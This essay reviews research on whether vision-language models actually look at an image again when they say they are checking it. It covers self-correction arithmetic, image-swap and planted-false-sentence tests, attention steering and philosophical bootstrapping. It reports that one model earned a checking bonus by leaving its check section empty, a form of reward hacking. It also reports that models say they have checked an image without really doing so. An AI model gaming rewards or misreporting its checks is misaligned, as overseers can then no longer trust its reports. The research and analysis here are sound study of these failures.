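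Medical images are among the hardest cases. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of medical questions, asking each model in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was correct. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and a little over 80% of their right ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, ranged from 52% to 60% across the datasets, where random guessing would get 50%. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often for ordinary images than for medical ones.

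Jin, Zhao and colleagues then designed a check that uses a narrower question than the original, for answers the model has already accepted. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, then identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the two answers, such as whether a shadow is on the left or the right. It looks for only that feature, with both answers hidden, and then decides which answer the observation supports. With this check, the models accepted about 40% of their wrong answers, and balanced accuracy rose to between 62% and 65% on four of the five datasets. It stayed at 52% on the fifth, a set of expert-level questions. The advantage of checking seems to depend on finding a small visual difference that shows which answer is right.

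### The arithmetic of correction

Even an informative check can lower accuracy if the model uses it to change its answers. In the earlier example, 900 of the model's 1,000 claims are true, and the check rejects half of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. If the model replaces every rejected claim, it replaces 50 false claims and 90 true ones. If it corrects 60% of those false claims and makes all of those true claims false, it repairs 30 claims and spoils 90, and accuracy falls from 90% to 84%.

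If r is the share of rejected false claims that the model repairs and s the share of rejected true claims that it spoils, then

new accuracy = a + (1 − a) · d · r − a · f · s

Accuracy improves only if

(1 − a) · d · r > a · f · s

In the example, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.09. The check would break even if it rejected 3.3% of true claims instead of 10%, or if two thirds of the true claims it rejected survived reconsideration.

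*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which studies self-correction in language models, reduces all this to two measurable quantities: the chance K that a model keeps a right answer and the chance R that it repairs a wrong one. In the notation above, K is 1 − fs and R is dr. The condition for a gain becomes

a < R / (R + 1 − K)

If a correction procedure fixes 30% of a model's wrong answers (R = 0.3) and keeps 90% of its right ones (K = 0.9), one round raises a model with 60% accuracy to 66% but lowers a model with 90% accuracy to 84%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to repeated rounds, treating both rates as constant. Accuracy then approaches 75% from either side, so the better model falls to 80.4% after the second round and keeps falling toward 75%. The paper describes this limit as an upper bound, but that is true only for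 a model that starts below it.

This explains why checking only uncertain photos helped An and colleagues. In a small sample where ResNet-50 was right 62% of the time, GPT-4V rejected 67% of the wrong guesses and 10% of the right ones, and accuracy rose to 78%. If 900 of 1,000 guesses were right, the same rates would mean rejecting 67 wrong guesses and 93 right ones. Replacing all the rejected guesses would then lower accuracy, even if the model corrected every wrong one. The check would probably reject fewer right guesses on easy photos, but checking every photo still lowered LLaVA's accuracy. Choosing which photos to check requires a confidence signal that already separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what self-checking was supposed to provide.

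A "correction gain" can also be positive when accuracy falls. Wu, Ding and colleagues define it as the share of wrong answers repaired minus the share of right answers spoiled. GPT-4o, working from its own critiques, gained 28.8 points. Repairing 40% of wrong answers and spoiling 11% of right ones would give about the same gain. Those rates would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points on *VISCO*'s answers, about 31% of which were wrong, but would lower it by about 6 points for a model that started at 90% accuracy.

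Low accuracy makes gains easier but doesn't guarantee them. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues fed the plain check's verdicts back to the medical models for five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The models corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of their initial errors, depending on the dataset, so they must also have changed roughly one in ten of their right answers to wrong ones. With the improved check, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started.

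A check can be much more useful if the model keeps its answers and changes only its confidence. In the example with 900 true claims, reporting 94% confidence after a pass and 64% after a failure leaves accuracy at 90% and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.70. For any pass-or-fail check with d greater than f, the AUROC is (1 + d − f) / 2, which equals balanced accuracy. This formula gives an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60 for the plain check on medical images, and between 0.52 and 0.65 for the improved one.

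## Whether a model looks again when it says it does

The second premise of the argument for self-checking is that the model looks at the image again when it checks. When the first answer was right, a tester can't tell from the wording of the reply whether the model did so, as the earlier example of the black cap showed. To find out, the tester has to make the picture and the text disagree. One group of researchers did this by changing the picture after the model had written about it, and another by putting a false sentence into the text.

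### Changing the picture partway through

VisualSwap, the test in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, uses 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematical and college-level questions. The two images in a pair look almost the same, but the same question has a different answer for each. In one pair an angle changes from 60° to 50°, and in another a purple cube becomes cyan. Annotators made the variants with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, and kept both images at the same resolution so that they produce the same number of visual tokens. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found every relevant difference.

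Each trial has four steps:

1. The model receives the first image and the question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the end of this text, as if the model had written it, which begins "Wait, let me check the figure again".
3. They replace the first image with the second, and the model processes the whole input afresh: the second image, the question and the text so far.
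4. The model continues writing, and the researchers mark its final answer against the second image.

A model that looked again should do about as well as one that sees the second image for the first time. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest model in the test, answers 88.8% of the questions correctly when it starts with the second image and 34.1% when that image replaces the first. A model that repeats a correct answer to the first image always gets the second one wrong. If looking again succeeds 88.8% of the time and not looking again always fails, the model looked again in about 38% of the trials.

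One table in the paper lists accuracy as 88.8% on the first image and 84.4% on the second. The labels are probably reversed, because according to a separate count, the model solved 675 of the 800 first images, which is 84.4%.

| | Instruct: fresh → after swap | Thinking: fresh → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
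| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% |

Thinking models lost more accuracy than their instruct counterparts in every family, and nearly three times as much in the two larger Qwen3-VL sizes. The difference was small for OpenVLThinker-7B, which lost 21.8 points, while the instruct model it was built on lost 19.3. Kimi's thinking version still got more questions right after the swap than its instruct version did, because it started with much higher accuracy.

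The paper concludes that size doesn't help, since accuracy fell by 39.4 points for the 8B thinking model and 54.6 for the 235B one. But the two models were about equally accurate after the swap, so the larger one's accuracy fell further mainly because it had been higher before. Among the instruct models, accuracy after the swap was 46.6% at 8B and about 61% at 32B and 235B, so size may have helped there.

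The choice of sentence doesn't explain the failure. The 235B thinking model averaged 36.5% accuracy across ten different wordings. It also wrote checking remarks on its own in 97% of its answers, and when the researchers swapped the image at those points, its accuracy was 35.3%. Of the 125 questions it had missed on the first image, it missed 80 again after the swap, and in 72 of those it made the same error.

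### Asking in a new message

The researchers then ended the model's answer and moved the request to check into a user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The second image, the question and the earlier reasoning stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4% for the 235B thinking model and from 36.6% to 67.5% for the 8B one. The instruct models gained 12 to 17 points. So the models could use the new image even with all their old reasoning still in context, but mostly didn't when the prompt to check was in their own text.

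Neither half of the change worked alone. The 235B thinking model scored 37.9% when the researchers added the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's but put no message between them. It scored 47.8% when they instead placed a stern warning of an "image hash mismatch" inside the model's own reasoning, even though the warning more or less revealed the swap.

Users of such a model are therefore better off asking for a second look in a new message than relying on the model's own "let me check". But the image changed in every one of these trials, so they don't show how often the same request would make a model abandon a right answer about an unchanged image.

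### Should a model expect the image to change?

Images don't normally change while a model is answering. A person who has copied a phone number from a sign would probably trust the note rather than walk back to check, and it would be a bit unfair to call them careless if someone had secretly repainted the sign.

The comparison doesn't quite fit, though, because in the third step the model processes everything again after the swap. Its input then contains only one image and a text that misdescribes it, just as it would if the model had misread that image in the first place. The model can pass the test without suspecting a swap, as long as it considers that its notes could be wrong, which is what the checking sentence is about.

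The researchers also swapped in completely unrelated images, a change that should be easy to detect. The 235B thinking model detected the swap 35.6% of the time, and 98.3% after a message from the user. The instruct version detected it 70.4% of the time without such a message.

The objection is partly right. A good model's notes are usually right, so trusting them is usually harmless, and the 54-point fall doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses in ordinary use. VisualSwap comes closer to measuring d from the previous section, the share of false claims that a check catches. It may even overestimate d, because the altered details are easy to read for a model that starts fresh, whereas a detail that a model has misread by itself may be just as hard to read the second time.

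### Changing one sentence instead

This objection does not apply to the experiment by Lyu and colleagues described earlier, in which the image stays the same and the model's reasoning begins with a false sentence, such as "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

The full test has 1,000 questions about photographs, 1,000 about charts, and 1,000 competition mathematics problems shown only as a picture of a page. Lyu and colleagues scored each model only on questions that it answered correctly both unaided and with a true sentence inserted. On those, the ten models recovered from the false sentence 50% of the time for photographs, 69% for charts and 78% for mathematics. Blue shorts are as plausible as black ones, but a false number in a chart or an equation often leads to an odd result, which may help the model detect the error.

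Individual models varied widely around the averages. On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16%, so the failure isn't inevitable, even in a model of moderate size.

Being confident in the right answer did not appear to help the models resist a false sentence. Lyu and colleagues selected photograph questions for which a model, when not given a false sentence, assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.99. Average recovery on these questions was 47.5%, slightly lower than on the full set, though some models had only a few dozen such questions.

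To test whether the models were simply sticking to their own text, Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a written description. On questions that a model could solve in both forms, recovery rose from 50% to 86%. For example, after the false sentence "The boy's hair is long," InternVL3.5-8B answered "long" when shown a photo of a skateboarder. Given a description instead, it picked out the phrase "short-haired blond skateboarder" and answered "short". Models can evidently override their own reasoning, but they do so much more often when the evidence is in words.

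A description could make the task easier by pointing to the relevant fact. The writers hadn't seen the questions, but in a subset of 500, Lyu and colleagues had to add the missing fact to 110 descriptions. On those 110, the recovery rate was 49 points higher with text than with the photograph, and on the other 390 it was still 31 points higher. For charts and mathematics the advantage was only about 9 points, and Qwen3.6-35B recovered slightly less often from descriptions than from photographs.

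### How the false sentence is put

In real use, a model that misreads a picture usually writes something like "Looking at the image, the shorts are blue." Adding those first four words to the planted sentence made the models more likely to follow it. Average recovery fell from 47% to 34% on a sample of 250 questions about photographs, and from 81% to 56% on a sample of 250 mathematics questions. ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on only 1.4% of the photographs. Writing that it has looked seems to make a model less likely to actually look, whereas the argument for self-checking depends on the opposite being true.

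Presenting the false sentence as a condition given in the problem had no consistent effect. On photographs, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery fell from 48% to 8%, while Kimi-VL-A3B's rose from 17% to 55%.

Moving the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's question also helped some models and hurt others. Kimi-VL-A3B recovered on 64% of the photographs when the claim came from the user, compared with 17% when the claim seemed to be its own thought. Gemma-4-26B, the best at overruling its own text, fell from 84% to 37% when the claim came from the user instead. A developer who tests whether a model stands up to a mistaken user therefore learns little about whether it would catch the same mistake in its own reasoning.

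Recovery on photographs improved slowly with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate was 14% for the 2B model, 37% for both the 4B and 9B models, and 50% for the 35B model. With written descriptions, the 4B model already recovered 89% of the time.

A few models corrected the error only after they had finished reasoning. In 2,914 of the 24,451 answers, the reasoning settled on the false answer, but in a quarter of those the model then gave the right one. Typically it started the task over in its reply to the user and answered from the image. A new message had a similar effect in VisualSwap. In both cases the model looked again after a break in the text, although neither experiment shows that the break caused this.

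### Closed models

Both tests require putting words into a model's answer and letting it continue. According to *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, the interfaces of closed models don't allow this, and some of these models also hide their full reasoning. All the results above therefore come from open models. It is not known whether the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look again when they say they do.

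Because Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a closed model, VisualSwap could test it only in the version with a new user message. It scored 86.1%, close to the 88.5% it reached when starting fresh. This version was an easier test because the new image arrived with the message and only a summary of the model's earlier reasoning was available. The result shows that Gemini can use a new picture when a user supplies one, which was already expected.

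### Is too little attention the cause?

The VisualSwap paper attributes the failure to insufficient attention to the image. It reports that this attention barely rises after a model writes "let me check the figure again" but rises sharply after a message from the user.

Their measurements support a weaker claim. They recorded the share of attention going to the image over the 100 tokens before and after each prompt. Averaged over the four layers they report for the 235B thinking model, this share rose from about 0.95% to 1.64% after the model's own checking sentence, and from 0.49% to 1.96% after the user's message. The second rise is larger mostly because it starts lower. Attention to the image was only about a fifth higher after the user's message than after the model's own sentence, yet accuracy was 85% after the message and 34% after the sentence. Such a small difference in attention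 would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole gap in accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues compared attention to the image in answers that recovered from the false sentence and answers that followed it, across four models and three kinds of question. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other three, attention to the image was 30–36% higher in the answers that recovered.

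They also checked whether the models attended to the right object. In MiMo-VL-7B, each part of the object in question received about 3.9 times as much attention as the rest of the photo when the model followed the false sentence, and 3.8 times when it recovered. In InternVL3.5-8B the figures were 1.5 and 3.1, so in that model recovery went with more attention to the object.

Another of their measurements suggests that recovery depends a lot on what the model writes next. They used the model's intermediate layers to measure whether it leaned towards the true or the false answer. Right after the false sentence, before the model had written anything, this lean almost never distinguished the answers that later recovered from those that didn't. Within the next 32 tokens, it distinguished them in both models they examined, although in MiMo-VL-7B only in the last few layers.

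Both groups then tried to force the models to look, with very different results:

| Model | Test | Change made | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | image swap | attention to image doubled, all layers | 36.6% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | image swap | attention to image doubled, all layers | 46.6% → 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | false sentence | image scores doubled, middle layers | 61.1% → 58.4% |
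| MiMo-VL-7B | false sentence | image scores doubled, middle layers | 70.3% → 70.8% |

Lyu and colleagues also tried SAVAA, an existing method that adjusts the boost at every step. SAVAA lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery by 2.5 points and raised MiMo-VL-7B's by 4.7. Lyu's team concludes that steering attention is ineffective, while the VisualSwap researchers treat their own 18.2-point gain as proof that attention is the cause.

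The two groups changed different quantities, however. A model gives each earlier token a score s, then a share of attention proportional to eˢ. VisualSwap doubled the shares, whereas Lyu and colleagues, according to their appendix, doubled the scores. Doubling a score of 1 raises eˢ from 2.7 to 7.4, but doubling a score of −1 lowers it from 0.37 to 0.14. Their change therefore strengthened the image tokens that the model already favoured and weakened others, so it may not have raised total attention to the image. They also changed fewer layers and used different models.

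The timing also differs. In VisualSwap, the checking sentence comes after a full chain of thought, when little attention is left on the image, whereas the planted sentence comes at the very start, when the model is still attending to the image. More attention to the image could easily help in VisualSwap and do nothing for the planted sentence. Even in VisualSwap, doubling that attention left the 8B thinking model at 54.8%, well short of the 67.5% it reached after a message from the user.

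### What the model has already written down

The VisualSwap researchers found that models did worse the more of their old reasoning they kept. The 235B thinking model answered 67.5% of the questions correctly after the swap when it kept only the first quarter of its reasoning, 41% when it kept three quarters, and 34% when it kept all of it. The researchers attribute this to the length of the retained reasoning.

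Experiments by Osaka and colleagues suggest that content matters more. They found that a model reasoning step by step needs the image until it has written down the relevant colours. They also ran a swap test of their own, without any sentence about checking. Partway through an answer about how many objects had a certain colour, they replaced the model's stored representation of the image with one from a different scene. This shifted the model's answers towards the count in the other scene if the model had not yet written the colours, but had less effect once it had.

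To separate content from length, Osaka and colleagues gave the model text that listed the objects' shapes and colours, or text of the same length that gave only the shapes. Blocking the image hardly reduced accuracy when the text included the colours, but accuracy still fell when it gave only the shapes. In VisualSwap, longer pieces of old reasoning also contain more of the facts that the question depends on, so the apparent effect of length may largely come from having those facts in writing. Lyu and colleagues cite *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) for a similar account, in which old evidence in the chain of thought competes with a fresh reading of the image.

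Working from notes is efficient and usually does no harm. It becomes a problem when the model then says it has checked the image, because rereading a note can't show that the note was wrong when the model wrote it.

### Doubts about the picture

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin and colleagues divided models' chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label the self-reflection in each. Remarks that questioned the argument became more common until about the middle and then declined. Those that questioned the picture became steadily rarer from the start, which Jin and colleagues see as neglect of the image. This steady decline could also mean that the models had already written down what they needed from the image. Osaka and colleagues also warn that falling attention to an image doesn't show that a model relies on it less.

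When Jin and colleagues then covered the crucial part of some images with a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt about both the picture and their reasoning. Since only the picture had changed, such remarks can't be pure habit. They may still come from the first look rather than a second one, because a mosaic is obvious straight away. Models that had just questioned whether they could see the answer seldom said that the image was insufficient, and often gave an answer anyway.

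In one example from Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 did better. It noticed the mosaic, zoomed in, found that the detail was missing and declined to answer. But o3 can crop and enlarge an image as it reasons, so it had obtained a new view instead of rechecking the old one.

### Teaching a model to look back

The best evidence that models do look again comes from *Look-Back* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2025). They instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check its work against the image in a specially marked section of its reasoning, and it did so in about 62% of its answers. In the paper's examples, attention to the image rose sharply inside that section and went to the right places, such as a yellow bus while the model was writing "yellow". Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 50.3%.

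This conflicts less with the VisualSwap results than it seems to, since attention also rose substantially there after a checking sentence, though not enough for the model to notice a changed picture. Yang and colleagues didn't swap images or plant false sentences, so their attention curves can't show whether the model would catch an error in the course of the marked section.

They then trained the model to use the section more reliably, first on examples in which OpenAI's o4-mini, given the correct answers, had inserted checks, and then through reinforcement learning with a small bonus for including the section. Over eight benchmarks, the original model averaged 61.8%, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 65.7%, and the two versions with look-back sections reached 67.6% and 67.3%. Most of the improvement would therefore have come without any looking back. With the bonus but without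 the o4-mini examples, the model averaged 66.7%, one point above ordinary reinforcement learning.

The gain was somewhat larger on TallyQA, a test of counting objects in photos. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 78.3%, compared with 81.2% for the version that checks in the middle of its reasoning and 79.2% for the version that checks after a first solution. Yang and colleagues suggest that an early check can confirm visual details in time. That would fit the finding that models depend less on the image once they have written down what they saw, but a two-point gap between the checking versions is weak evidence.

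The failed attempt with the older Qwen2-VL is perhaps more instructive. That model learned to open the marked section and close it again with nothing inside, which still earned the bonus for checking. The stronger model filled the section with sensible text, but the bonus was the same whether or not that text drew on the image.

### Prompting a check or training one

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence such as "Let me check this condition against the image" after a doubtful claim. As reported earlier, Lyu and colleagues found that this helped all ten models on photographs but made some of them worse on charts. It also did harm in mathematics, where GLM-4.1V-9B's recovery from false sentences fell by 13.5 points. When the sentence was true, the model gave wrong answers to 16% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

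Lyu and colleagues call this over-correction, meaning that the prompt makes a model doubt correct steps. But that isn't always what goes wrong. In one of their examples, the inserted sentence was true, and Qwen3.6-35B confirmed it against the chart. The model then lost track of the question, which asked for the difference between two numbers, and gave "True" as its final answer.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to train the habit. They fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false sentence, compares it with the image and reaches the right answer. They trained a control version on the same questions, but with true sentences at the start. They then tested both versions on 750 new questions. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of false sentences from which the model recovered. The second is the share of questions it still got right when the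 inserted sentence was true. The second number is 100% in the first row by definition, because the test includes only questions that the original model got right with a true sentence inserted.

| InternVL3.5-8B | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 74% / 100% |
| With a sentence prompting a check | 63% / 99% | 85% / 90% | 77% / 86% |
| Trained on true sentences (control) | 58% / 99% | 71% / 84% | 79% / 82% |
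| Trained on recoveries | 81% / 99% | 90% / 94% | 94% / 96% |

Training on recoveries beat the prompt at catching false sentences on all three kinds of question, and it did less damage when the sentence was true. Overall recovery rose from 61% to 88%, compared with 70% for the control. For MiMo-VL-7B, it rose from 70% to 85%, while the control fell to 59%. The training also helped with sentences that began with "Looking at the image", which were not in the training data. On those sentences, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rose from 44% to 87%.

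The comparison with the control slightly overstates the method's benefit. The control version of InternVL3.5-8B hit the length limit before finishing in 135 of the 750 tests with a false sentence, compared with 42 for the version trained on recoveries. Counting only finished answers, but including questions the original model couldn't solve, the control was right 72% of the time and the version trained on recoveries 84%. The 11-point advantage is still substantial, but smaller than the 19-point gap that Lyu and colleagues emphasise.

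Planted sentences also differ from the mistakes a model makes itself. The closest test of those used 250 questions about photographs, with no sentence inserted. The original InternVL3.5-8B answered 68% correctly, the control 71% and the version trained on recoveries 78%. Among finished answers, though, the control was slightly more accurate, at 86% against 83%. Training the model to reject planted errors didn't clearly make it better at reading ordinary photographs than training it on the same training questions without errors.

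## Whether a second look by the same model is independent evidence

The third premise of the argument for self-checking is that the check makes different mistakes from the first look. One reason to doubt this is that a model that does look again uses the same network to process the same visual tokens.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by picturing the timetable page from memory. The remembered page can't confirm the remembered time unless there is some way to test the page. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind this, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares this kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to assure oneself that what it says is true.

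A second look by the same model can catch an error that happened by chance on the first look, but not one the model makes every time. Similarly, a second copy of a newspaper would reveal that a smudge had turned a 3 into an 8 in the first copy, but not that the reporter had the number wrong. Models make both kinds of error about pictures.

### Testing a gauge against itself

Philosophers call the general problem bootstrapping. The standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, is a driver named Roxanne who has never found out whether her fuel gauge works. In fact it does. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

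1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. Roxanne does the same every day, whatever the reading, and finds the gauge right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Step 1 comes from looking at the gauge and step 2 from trusting it. Step 3 follows from them by logic, and step 5 follows from step 4 by induction. Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes and her gauge are both reliable, so a reliabilist has to accept steps 1 and 2, and the rest seems to follow. Yet she has never compared the gauge with anything but itself. The problem remains even without the induction, because if she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, one reading would be enough to "prove" that it was always right.

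Stewart Cohen, who named the problem of easy knowledge in 2002, gave an example about seeing. Someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it isn't a white table under red light. A single look seems to have ruled out trick lighting, although a white table under red light would have looked the same.

Cohen blamed any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before one has a reason to think the source reliable. The simple solution is to require that reason first, but people have to use their eyes before they can test them. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that the requirement over-intellectualises knowledge, and James Van Cleve has argued that it can lead to scepticism.

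### A check has to be able to fail

Titelbaum proposes a narrower diagnosis, based on the old idea that an investigation can't support a conclusion it could never have undermined. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator has no justification for a claim beforehand, knows that the investigation won't give her any for the opposite claim, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Roxanne's procedure meets all three conditions if it can justify anything, since she knows in advance that she will judge the gauge correct whatever it reads.

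His other example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear love stories either way, so it would be absurd for him to count them as evidence for the rumour, even if the rumour is right and every story is true.

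Vogel had anticipated something like this diagnosis and objected that the process by which people know they are conscious can't give a negative result either, yet is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that the first condition fails in this case, because nobody ever lacks justification for believing they are conscious and then investigates whether they are.

The idea applies to a model's check without assuming that models have beliefs. Suppose a model says the three-legged peacock has two legs because it expects birds to have two legs, and the same expectation determines the result of the check. The check would pass whether the picture showed two legs or three, so a pass is no evidence that the answer is right. Now suppose a model counts four black caps when there are five, but would count correctly on most attempts. A recount could easily give five, so a second count of four would be some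 evidence for the first.

### What a shared blind spot costs

The value of a pass depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of true claims that pass / share of false claims that pass)

Suppose the first look is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and the check passes 95% of correct claims. If the check catches 60% of errors, it passes the other 40%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. That raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, or 90% confidence. If the check repeats most of the first look's mistakes and catches only 10% of errors, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and confidence rises only to 81%.

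A failed check is also weaker evidence of an error when the catch rate is lower. A claim that fails has a 25% chance of being true if the catch rate is 60%, but a 67% chance if the catch rate is 10%. At the lower rate, the model would usually be wrong to abandon the claim.

A model that reported 90% after every pass would therefore be well calibrated in the first case and nine points overconfident in the second. Its own records wouldn't show which case it was in. If it treated every claim that passed as true, as Roxanne does with her readings, it would conclude that no error had ever got through. The pass rate wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because 94% of claims pass in the second case, but 94% would also pass the better check if the first look were right 98% of the time. Finding the real catch rate requires testing the model on pictures with known answers, just as checking Roxanne's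 readings requires a dipstick in the tank.

### Slips and systematic errors

Here, a slip is an error a model makes on some attempts at the same picture but not others, while a systematic error is one it makes nearly every time.

Repetition has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. If a model answers a two-choice question five times independently, with a 20% chance of error each time, the majority answer is wrong about 6% of the time. When the chance of error is 90%, that rises to 99%. Majority voting improved accuracy by a few points on the geometry questions described earlier, so some of the errors there must have been slips.

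Repeated checks have the same limitation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false and the check catches 60% of errors. If each error has an independent 60% chance of being caught each time, only about 13 of the 200 survive three checks, and a claim that passes all three is true 98% of the time. If the check instead always catches the same 120 errors and misses the other 80, a claim that passes has about a 91% chance of being true, however many times it is checked. A single round of checking can't distinguish the two cases, because it catches about 120 errors in both.

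### Familiar objects with one detail changed

The test in which Vo and colleagues added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo also reveals systematic errors. They changed one detail in pictures of familiar subjects, including animals, flags and chessboards, so that a puma had five legs or a flag had an extra star. Five leading models of the time correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, about 76% of all answers matched the familiar version instead.

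The researchers then asked each model to double-check its answer, and average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 19.75%. Accuracy rose by about four points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by less than half a point for OpenAI's o4-mini. If no right answers became wrong, the models corrected about 3% of their wrong ones. They may have doubted a few more without finding the right number. Telling the models beforehand to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture helped less, raising accuracy by 1.9 points.

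They also put every question to two of the models five times:

| | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| Questions answered correctly at least once | 30.2% | 22.9% |
| Share of answers that matched the most common one | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 84.7% | 97.8% |

If Claude's errors had been slips spread evenly over the questions, five attempts would have produced at least one right answer to 59% of them, but the actual figure was 23%. Based on the table, about 92% of Claude's wrong answers and 87% of o4-mini's came from questions that the model missed all five times. Here agreement and stated confidence were both high, but accuracy was below 20%.

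People also make this mistake when they have very little time. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 volunteers, in groups with different viewing times. Those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly half the time, and about a third of their answers matched the usual number. With two seconds, accuracy reached 94%. The five models averaged 2% on the same task. A longer look gives a person more information, but a model receives the whole image at the start, and asking it to look again adds nothing to the visual tokens.

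The information about the extra leg may already be in those tokens. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. If the language model overrides good visual information, a second look gives it the same information to override again. This evidence comes from one very small model, though, and the classifier may have detected traces of image editing rather than the extra leg, because the five-legged animals had probably been through an extra round of editing.

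Even when the five main models saw the original animal and the altered one side by side, they reported different numbers of legs in only 12% of the pairs, although guessing would have given 50%. Removing the background from the altered pictures helped much more, raising average accuracy from 17% to 38%, but unlike a request to double-check, it changed the picture the models saw.

All these pictures were chosen to contradict what models expect, so they can't show how common systematic errors are in ordinary photographs, where those expectations are usually right. Newer models have improved, though unevenly. GPT-5 reached 31% overall and 85% on counting chess pieces, but only 5% on counting legs.

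### Errors that travel through the conversation

The five repeated attempts each started afresh, but when a model checks its answer within the same conversation, the earlier text can also influence the result. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how false statements spread through six-turn conversations about real photographs.

In the first two turns, the user asks about things in the picture. In the third, the user makes a false assumption, for example by asking why an animal is running when there is no such animal. In the fourth, the user refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and in the fifth, the user asks the model to draw a conclusion from that detail. The model has to reject the assumption to get these turns right. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table shows accuracy over 2,000 conversations, with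 GPT-5 as the judge.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 2% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false assumption more than half the time when it first appeared, but only about one time in ten two turns later. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulating text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it, since accuracy recovers when the user points back to the image. The drop isn't inevitable, since Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 showed almost none.

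The recovery in the last turn is probably smaller than it looks. All the models in the table except LLaVA did better in turn 6 than in turn 1, before anyone had misled them, which suggests that the final questions are easier or that the instruction hints at the answer. The researchers also say that this turn doesn't measure whether a model recovers by itself, because the user prompts it. Since the falsehood in turn 3 comes from the user, the later failures reflect both trust in the earlier conversation and deference to the user, and show less about how a model treats a mistake that is entirely its own.

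The proposed remedy works partly by blending in predictions that the model makes from the image and the current question, without the earlier conversation. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's turn-5 accuracy only from 3.2% to 3.5%. One likely reason is that the turn-5 question repeats the false detail, so leaving out the earlier conversation doesn't remove it.

Both the text of the conversation and the model's training can thus make a second look repeat the first one's error. A fresh conversation with a neutral question removes the misleading text, and a model that has just been misled may well then see the image correctly. Errors from training remain, as the repeated attempts at the altered pictures show.

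### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The altered pictures, released in 2025, were designed to mislead. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 simple prompts, some with images and some in text only. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

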